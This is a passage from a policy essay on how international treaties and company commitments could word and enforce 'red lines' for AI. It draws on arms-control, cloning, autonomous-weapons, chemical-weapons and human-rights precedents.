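The same words also leave gaps. A laser built to burn out tank sights is lawful even if it blinds a gunner looking through one, because the injury is collateral. A laser designed to dazzle for a few seconds is also lawful, even if it sometimes does permanent damage. A state may develop, manufacture and store the forbidden weapon, because Article 1 covers only use and transfer.

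An AI ban limited to systems "specifically designed" for a prohibited use would cover very little, because general-purpose models acquire dangerous skills along with useful ones, and their developers rarely set out to create the dangerous ones. For example, OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra specifically to attack computer networks, but classified its cyber abilities as critical. The phrase would suit a rule against custom-made tools, such as software built to generate child abuse images. A red line on weapons or cyberattacks needs to refer to what a system can do or what it does.

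### The cloning declaration

Negotiations over human cloning failed because governments could not agree on how much to ban. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and there was already agreed wording to use. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1998, named it as a practice contrary to human dignity that "shall not be permitted".

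The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well. They feared that a partial ban would imply approval of the rest. Britain, which licensed its first such research project in 2004, would not accept a total ban. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years, and the full Assembly later shortened the delay to one. Delegates then gave up on a treaty and began work on a declaration.

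The Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The 84 votes were 71 per cent of those cast for or against, but 44 per cent of the UN's 191 members. The declaration calls on states to "prohibit all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", which lets each government decide which forms are incompatible. Britain voted against the text despite this ambiguity and announced that it would not change its policy on research.

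An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Many governments might agree to ban the release of systems that copy themselves without permission, while some insist on banning all training of more powerful models. A drafter can protect the narrower agreement with a clause stating that the treaty does not imply approval of anything it leaves out. The clause might not satisfy governments that want the wider ban, but it addresses their main objection to accepting the narrower one.

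### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in 2013. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. CCW members began discussing them the following year. The phrase was popular partly because it was hard to oppose, but governments still had to decide what counted as meaningful control.

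The United States preferred the wording of a Pentagon directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that somebody can intervene, whereas a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch. "Appropriate" also allows the level to be low. The chair of the CCW's expert group, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, combined the two terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he then asked delegations whether the phrase allowed indirect control, for instance before a system chooses its target, and which features of the context should count.

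Suppose an army sends a drone to search five square kilometres of desert for two hours and destroy any enemy radar it finds. If "meaningful human control" means approving each strike, the drone doesn't qualify. Under "context-appropriate" wording it might qualify, because its commander has limited the place, the time and the type of target. Using the same drone to hunt armed men in a city would be much harder to defend. The compromise wording therefore distinguishes between cases, but it relies on officers agreeing about the context.

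The expert group's draft had two tiers, prohibiting some systems and regulating the others. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partners asked for a protocol with the same structure in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*. In the December 2025 version of the draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the prohibitions begin with weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", inherently indiscriminate weapons and any others that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The second tier limits how lawful systems can be used, on matters such as targets, duration and area.

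The draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) borrows much of its language. Its words about superfluous injury come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which already forbids weapons that cause it. Many governments could accept the prohibitions because they added little to existing law. The draft uses weaker verbs for the newer idea of human control. It says human judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it through various measures, whereas the old prohibitions open with "It is prohibited".

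In a working paper for the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed a prohibition with new content, a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The words "or used" close one of the gaps in the laser protocol, because an army could not escape the ban by showing that it had bought the weapon for another purpose.

The expert group finished its text in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" governed the definition of an autonomous weapon. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Defining the weapon by its capability is the opposite of the approach in the laser protocol, and it is a useful precedent for an AI red line based on capability.

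The duties attached to that definition became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the applicable law from all international law to humanitarian law. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, adds that Russia and the United States deleted a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI. States may have accepted a broad definition because few new obligations depended on it.

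The final text, which followed thirteen years of debate, still requires control and human judgement but omits the word "meaningful". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the group adopted the text that these references "do not establish new legal standards" beyond humanitarian law.

### The November 2026 review conference

In November 2026 the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the expert group's text. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that wanted to begin negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (55 per cent). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

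*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
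| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2.00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase is almost identical to wording Moscow had accepted decades earlier in the convention's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Borrowing agreed language saves time when governments want the same result, but it can't overcome a government's objection to that result.

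The conference president confirmed part of this account, telling reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

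The phrase "without prejudging its nature", from the group's previous mandate, may have made this outcome easier to reach. In its briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament called that mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The phrase allowed opponents of a treaty to work on its possible contents for three years, but it also meant that nobody had agreed to put those contents in a treaty when they were ready.

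### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a complete draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Under Article I, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so.

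This follows the pattern of the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I restricts the state's own conduct, and Article IV requires the state to "prohibit and prevent" the same conduct on its territory. A foreign ministry lawyer would recognise both duties. But the draft bans superintelligence whatever its purpose, while the biological treaty defines its banned agents by purpose. In this the draft is closer to the 1996 nuclear test ban, which covers "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", including one for peaceful engineering.

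A ban on superintelligence would be harder to verify than a test ban. Seismometers around the world register a test explosion, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, and by the time evaluators could confirm that one existed, the treaty would already have failed. The definition is also very demanding, because the word "all" excludes a system that outperforms people at everything except one minor task.

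The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore relies on other articles to put the ban into practice. These would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s (advanced AI chips) provide outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

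These limits prohibit more than Article I does. A company that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a mediocre translation model would breach the treaty without coming close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because they accept that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their limit.

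Better algorithms make a given amount of computing more powerful, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would weaken verification. Nuclear treaties don't face the same problem, because research does not make a kilogram of enriched uranium more explosive. Neither the biological nor the chemical weapons treaty bans research in this way. Inspectors can count chips, but research is harder to monitor, so they would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

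The political bargain also differs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and promised the others access to peaceful nuclear technology. MIRI's draft offers other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but the United States and China would both have to stop what their companies are doing. In return, they would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement. That might attract the two governments, though India or France could object to rules that two competitors control. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

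### Withdrawal clauses

Even arms control treaties with absolute prohibitions usually let parties withdraw, which ends their obligations under the treaty. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to make the weapons, but Article XIII lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a nearly identical clause.

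*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July 2026, assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, while a few weaker states stay outside. Signatories need a way to relax the cap if AI becomes safer and to leave if the agreement fails. The treaties Finke surveys mainly regulate the exit of individual states, and none specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement.

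He recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Any state could leave during that period in extraordinary circumstances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent for the fixed period. It ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its parties had to extend it either for a limited time or indefinitely. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely.

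Finke notes that even without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw or if all parties consent. Under narrow conditions, a state can also cite an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for withdrawing. Finke suggests that such a change might occur if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

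Finke proposes a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long. An outsider that acquired enough chips to match the signatories would still have to build a data centre, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond before the rival was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study.

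That calculation protects the signatories' technological lead. Someone who supports a red line because the technology is dangerous no matter who has it would want a longer withdrawal period, with inspections and talks before the departing state could resume training. But a major power might refuse to join if it had to wait a year while a competitor built the technology.

North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why a drafter should define the withdrawal procedure precisely. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. An AI treaty could specify that a suspended notice lapses and that each new attempt requires the full notice period.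 It could also require the withdrawing state to produce evidence of the extraordinary event that it says justifies leaving, although governments have usually kept the right to judge for themselves whether such an event has occurred.

### Human-rights wording

Human-rights law is a second source of wording, and it concerns how governments and companies treat people. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement from a British advocacy organisation, argues that red lines create no new obligations because they apply existing law to AI. It proposes prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It argues that the harm in these uses is inherent in their purpose and that no safeguard is enough.

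The claim helps diplomats, because a government finds it awkward to reject a duty it has already accepted. But Global Partners Digital overstates the law when it writes that human-rights law binds companies as well as states, because the main treaties bind only states. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights describe a corporate responsibility to respect rights, but they are not a treaty and carry no penalties.

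Existing law is also less absolute than the phrase "red line" suggests. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, and judges usually ask whether a measure was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Suppose police scan 100,000 faces at a railway station and the software wrongly flags 100 people, or one in 1,000. A court might accept this during an hour's search for a kidnapped child but reject it as a permanent measure against shoplifters. If supporters of a use line against mass surveillance want to ban both, they need a flat prohibition instead of the treaty's wording.

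The UN human rights office takes a more conditional approach. Its June 2026 report recommends that states refrain from or prohibit deployment in high-risk settings, such as policing and border control, where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. A police force with convincing safeguards could therefore go ahead, which the advocates' version would not allow.

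Drafters who want an absolute ban can borrow language from human-rights law. The 1984 Convention against Torture allows "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" to justify torture, including war and public emergency. This wording would suit a ban on AI systems that help interrogators torture prisoners, but few governments would accept it for surveillance, since nearly all of them use some surveillance in emergencies.

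| | Arms-control wording | Human-rights wording |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | Weapons, materials and facilities | The treatment of people |
| Usual limit | A ban, often with permitted purposes | A test of necessity and proportionality, with a few absolute bans |
| Who judges compliance | Other governments, sometimes with inspectors | Courts and expert committees, often after a complaint |
| Leaving | Usually possible after notice | Sometimes impossible without general consent |
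| AI limits it fits best | Weapons, cyberattacks, superintelligence | Surveillance, social scoring, manipulation |

In 1997, North Korea also tried to withdraw from the covenant on civil and political rights. The covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that it is not the kind of treaty that implies a right to withdraw, because the rights belong to the people living in each country and stay with them when governments change. Under that reasoning, a limit on AI surveillance would be harder to abandon than a cap on training.

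Arms-control wording suits the United States, China and Russia better than human-rights wording, because it lets them exchange obligations as military powers without exposing their policing to outside review. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Yet it was among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were ready to, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays The Guardian. Arms-control wording still does not guarantee support from the United States or Russia, as the Geneva conference showed.

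Human-rights wording suits the EU's member states, which already ban some uses of AI, and Latin American countries that accept the authority of a regional human rights court. It also suits governments with no leading AI developers, which have more reason to worry about what AI does to their citizens than about an arms race they are not in. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI uses this wording, and even China and the United States accepted human-rights language in the non-binding General Assembly resolution of March 2024. But Russia and the United States helped narrow the legal basis of a possible weapons treaty to the law of war, which leaves out human-rights law.

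## Whom the limit binds: developers, states or both

Arms-control treaties place duties on states, whereas the five red lines in the IDAIS statement from Beijing begin with "No AI system should", which places the duty on software. In the same statement, IDAIS also assigns tasks to developers, regulators and an unnamed "we", who should register large training runs. This "we" presumably means governments, since scientists have no power to register training runs.

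The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an agreement, but it would hold "all advanced AI providers" accountable. It doesn't specify who would hold them accountable, or whether an army that trains its own model counts as a provider.

### One line with three subjects

The World Economic Forum's "No breaking into computer systems" is short enough to show how much depends on the subject of the sentence. A drafter could write:

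- **Developer:** "A developer shall ensure that its AI systems do not break into computer systems."
- **Host state:** "A state in which a developer trains or runs AI systems shall prevent those systems from breaking into computer systems."
- **Every state:** "No state shall use AI systems to break into computer systems, and every state shall prevent anyone on its territory from doing so."

A limit that binds only developers has no effect until a country enacts it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's patient records while a company is testing it. Under a national law, a regulator could inspect the company's logs and fine the company, and the hospital could perhaps sue for its losses. But the hospital's government would have no claim against the company's government, because that government never promised anything.

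The host-state version creates that claim, although it would be hard to prove. A state is usually responsible for its own failure to prevent harm, rather than for what private companies do, and the International Court of Justice has treated the duty to prevent as a duty to make a serious effort. In 2007 the court held that Serbia had not committed genocide at Srebrenica but had breached its duty to prevent it, because it had not used the means available to it. By the same reasoning, a host state that had licensed the company and inspected its test facilities might not be in breach, even though the agent reached the records. A drafter can make the duty firmer by listing the required steps, so that a state breaches the rule if it skips one.

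Only the version that names every state covers an intelligence service that uses the same agent on purpose. Large powers would probably refuse that version as written, since their intelligence services break into foreign computers as part of their work.

| Subject of the rule | Who can sue | Whom inspectors can visit | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Regulators and perhaps victims, in national courts | The company, under national law | Fines, a sales ban, prosecution of managers |
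| Host state | Other states, if a court has jurisdiction over both | Facilities on its territory, if it has agreed to inspections | Loss of treaty rights, sanctions by other states |
| Every state | Other states, on the same condition | Facilities in any member state, including government ones if the treaty covers them | The same, for a state's own programmes as well |

States can be slow to punish one another, even for a clear breach. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a 2020 finding that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. It was the first time the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on using chemical weapons.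 The other members suspended Syria's right to vote in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies in two stages, in which states first make a promise and then pass laws. In Article I each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons. As OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) puts it, the Convention "is not self-executing", so each member has to give its obligations effect in its own law. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, sets out how:

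1. **Territory.** Each state must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and organisations such as companies, from doing anything on its territory that the treaty forbids states to do. It must make such acts a crime. The duty extends to other places under its jurisdiction.
2. **Places under its control.** A state must not permit the forbidden activities in any place it controls, which would include territory that its army occupies.
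3. **Nationals abroad.** It must extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they act. This step covers only natural persons.
4. **Legal assistance.** States must cooperate with one another and give appropriate legal help, for instance with evidence.
5. **A national authority.** Each state must designate or set up a body that deals with the OPCW and the other members.
6. **Reporting.** It must inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

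Article VII also requires states to keep confidential any information they receive in confidence from the OPCW. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because test results can reveal trade secrets and ways to misuse a model. Inspectors can also enter private premises. The OPCW can inspect plants that produce the listed chemicals, according to *Information About the Convention*, a page from India's national authority, NACWC.

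The word "anything" in the first step extends the full list of things that states may not do to everyone under a state's jurisdiction. The drafters did not write a separate, weaker list of offences for companies. Some national laws also explicitly cover the government and its officials. Canada's *An Act to implement the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development ...* has a section headed "Binding on Her Majesty", so it applies to the government as well as to private persons. Under Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* law, neither official capacity nor superior orders is a defence.

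Many states took a long time to legislate. In an OPCW count from about 2011, some 14 years after the treaty came into force, 132 members (70 per cent) had reported laws criminalising the forbidden activities, and 114 (61 per cent) had extended those laws to their nationals abroad. A similar delay would matter less for a rule on training advanced AI if training still needed a very large data centre, because few countries have one. A company can serve customers from almost anywhere, so the delay would matter more for a rule on deployment.

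Copying a treaty's words into criminal law can also produce strange cases. American prosecutors used the act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, door and mailbox. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. Similarly, a law against "assisting an AI system to copy itself" could be used to prosecute a student for backing up a laptop that had an AI model on it.

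### A developer in three countries

Suppose an AI treaty copies Article VII and forbids anyone to train or release a system that fails a certain test. A developer trains such a system in country A, sells access to it in country B and has a parent company in country C.

If all three have joined, A has the clearest duty because the data centre is on its territory. A must prohibit the training run and can send police to stop it. B must prohibit the release, but the company has no office in B and the model runs on servers in A, so it is unclear whether the company acts on B's territory when a customer there logs in. A developer can supply a model's answers to another country without moving the model, whereas nerve gas has to be shipped across the border. The drafter should therefore define release as making a system available to users in a country, wherever the servers are. EU law already regulates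 companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever the companies are based.

C's position depends on what the parent company did at home. The chemical treaty also forbids states to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, so if the company's board met in C and approved money for the training run, that might count as assistance on C's territory. C must also be able to prosecute any of its citizens who worked on the run in A. But Article VII's duty to extend criminal law to conduct abroad covers only natural persons, not companies, so C could imprison the engineers and still let the company keep the model.

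The gap widens if A stays outside the treaty, because nobody then has a duty to stop the training run. B can close its market, and C can pursue its own citizens and perhaps the parent company, but the system will still exist.

A drafter can narrow this gap by adding companies to the rule on nationals abroad. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials is a precedent, since it requires its members to make companies liable as well as individuals. The rule would also have to reach subsidiaries, or a firm could register a new one in A and claim that the subsidiary acted alone. *The Great American AI Act*, a US discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines an "affiliate" by control, including firms under common control. Its definition refers only to control through an intermediary, so a treaty drafter would need to add direct ownership.

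### What developers would have to show

In September 2024 the scientists from the Beijing meeting and others spent three days in Venice discussing how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), names who is bound, which the Beijing red lines did not. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to prove to their national authorities that no system they build or release will breach limits like the five from Beijing.

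Under this scheme, a developer would first test its model against an early-warning threshold, a level of capability indicating that the model may cross or come close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case before deployment. IDAIS defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model and shut it down if it operated in conditions the safety case did not cover.

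Governments would have duties too, though some are worded more weakly. States "should mandate" regular testing and independent audits, but they "could require" independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. That approval is optional, even though it is the only step at which someone outside the company could stop a model. A new international body would ensure that states adopt minimum measures, such as model registration and agreed tripwires, and it could make market access conditional on compliance.

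The scientists also want states to recognise one another's safety frameworks, so that a developer does not have to prove the same thing in every country. Aviation regulators save time by relying on one another in this way, but a mistake by the home regulator can spread to everyone who trusts it. In March 2019, after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator that had certified it did. Mutual recognition in an AI treaty should leave each state the same power to refuse a system that another state has approved.

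The Venice scheme is much closer to a law than the Beijing list. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Noema magazine's version of the statement, adds a bracketed note describing the Beijing lines as "prohibiting development" of certain systems, which the scientists had not written in March. But the Venice scheme depends on a developer that answers to a domestic authority, and a defence ministry that trains its own model may answer only to its own government. The scientists say that verification could one day cover other states' claims, but they don't set any red lines for states themselves.

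### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention (2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention applies to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and Article 3 specifies whose activities it covers.

Each party to the convention "shall apply" it to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. The convention therefore covers a city that uses software to allocate housing, even if a contractor runs the program.

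For other private companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it must declare how it will do this. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that a party need not pass new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A party can change its declaration at any time.

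Three of the signatories have declared so far how they will cover private companies, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. A bank in Oslo and a bank in Kyiv could therefore use the same lending software under quite different rules, with both governments complying with the convention.

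This choice matters for red lines because most leading AI developers are private companies that rarely act on behalf of a public authority. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's treatment of the two groups to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

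The rest of Article 3 removes three more areas from the convention's scope. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, "regardless of the type of entities" carrying them out, according to the explanatory report. A private contractor for an intelligence service can therefore be exempt, although its work must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless the testing could interfere with rights. National defence is excluded altogether. The negotiators took that clause from the Council of Europe's founding statute, under which the organisation does not deal with defence.

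In its public summary of the convention, the Council of Europe lists the "possibility" for authorities to ban or suspend certain uses of AI and adds "red lines" in brackets. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government therefore decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them. One government could comply by considering live facial recognition in shopping centres and concluding that no ban was necessary, while another could ban it under the same clause.

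Even these duties are not yet in force. By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The convention comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last of these ratifications arrived on 10 January, it would take effect on 1 May.

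Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay. A minister can sign in a morning, but ratification can require a parliamentary vote and a legal review. Also, once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will start to interpret it and monitor what governments do. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories already gain some credit for supporting it. Their one duty in the meantime is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

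Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the convention's effect. Supporters can reply that the flexible wording let governments with very different laws sign, and that they can tighten their declarations later. According to the explanatory report, approaches to private companies are expected to develop over time. But Article 3 offers little to a drafter who wants a red line on advanced AI, because each of its exceptions leaves out someone who might build or use a dangerous system.

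### Promises that companies make themselves

Companies can also accept limits without waiting for a treaty. On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers in Seoul issued their statement on thresholds, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and publish a framework for staying below them. If it could not keep the risks below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

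The companies included Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement in a personal capacity, and Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute. Commitments of this kind can therefore include a Chinese firm and a state-backed laboratory that an American or European law would not cover. Their weakness is that each company writes the limit it promises to respect. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but need not approve them.

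On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative Western Journal, quotes much of the text. Under the accord, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

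The accord has no thresholds, and none of its four layers requires a company to stop. It creates no government auditor or common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". The signatories say it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

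Each company will ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which comes close to the Forum's red line. This wording identifies who is bound and describes a behaviour, which is more than the Beijing cyberattack line does. But "unintended" leaves out any intrusion that the company or its customer wanted, such as a model breaking into a foreign ministry for an intelligence service.

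| | Venice scheme | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Scientists and governments | Each company | Nobody; the companies will agree on standards and best practices |
| When a developer must stop | When it cannot show that its system is safe, if states require approval | When it cannot keep risks below its own threshold | The accord sets no such point |
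| Who checks | Independent auditors and a domestic authority | Mainly the company | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What a breach costs | Possibly access to markets | Reputation | Reputation |

The accord provides for better checking than the Seoul commitments, but it has no equivalent of their promise to stop. A government could combine the two by setting a public threshold and requiring an outside auditor to confirm that a model is below it.

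### The case for each duty-bearer

One argument for binding developers first is that there are so few of them. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments at one summit, and six signed the White House accord at one meeting, while only one party has ratified the Council of Europe's convention in two years. Developers also hold the logs and the model and can shut it down, so they can act within hours of finding a problem.

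Supporters of binding states reply that companies signed quickly because they gave up little. A company can rewrite its framework when a competitor pulls ahead, and its promise does not bind a new firm or anyone who steals the model. Domestic law would solve much of this, and a few such laws might cover the leading developers, since most are in the United States and China. But each government would want to know that the other was holding its own companies to the same limit, which states usually arrange through a treaty.

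The strongest reason to bind states is that they would be responsible for some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Armies and intelligence services can train their own models or order a company to adapt one, and a company that has made only a voluntary promise will find it hard to refuse its own government. States are also the only parties that can prosecute a developer, seize its equipment or stop chip exports. Critics answer that states have a strong incentive to exempt their own programmes and often escape punishment when they cheat. They also argue that controls on private companies would restrain governments that depend on them for AI, but this is true only while the companies are free to refuse a government's demands.

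Concordia AI's summary of a safety workshop in Singapore describes a division of labour in which national governments would require risk assessments and reports, while international cooperation would concentrate on safeguards against catastrophe and on defining red lines. This is sensible, but it does not settle whether the international red lines bind the governments themselves. The chemical treaty does bind governments, as does the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues. An AI treaty could likewise have each state accept the limit for itself and then apply it to companies, using the Venice scheme for the rules on developers.

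### What a defence exemption removes

A red line that names only developers can lose most of its effect through exceptions that each look reasonable. Suppose the rule is "No developer shall release an AI system that can attack computer networks on its own", with exceptions modelled on the Council of Europe's. A company trains such a system under a contract with its defence ministry. The research exception applies while the system is in the laboratory, and the defence exception applies when the company delivers it to the army. If an intelligence service then asks the company to run the system for it, the security exception covers the company too.

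The rule would apply to the company only if it sold the system to civilian customers. The explanatory report keeps such dual-use systems within the convention, but only insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. The army's copy is just as dangerous as the one the company may not sell, and someone could steal it. Companies would also have a new reason to seek defence contracts, which would let them keep developing systems they could not release.

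The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is tolerable in a law about consumer products and public services, but would be much less so in a red line against catastrophic cyberattacks or new biological weapons, because a state programme might be the most likely source of the danger.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem because its general purpose criterion exempts purposes instead of institutions. An army may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but it gets no exemption for being an army. A drafter could likewise narrow what an AI rule forbids and then apply it to everyone:

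> Each State Party undertakes never to deploy, and shall prohibit any person under its jurisdiction from deploying, an AI system that attacks computer networks without the order of a responsible person.

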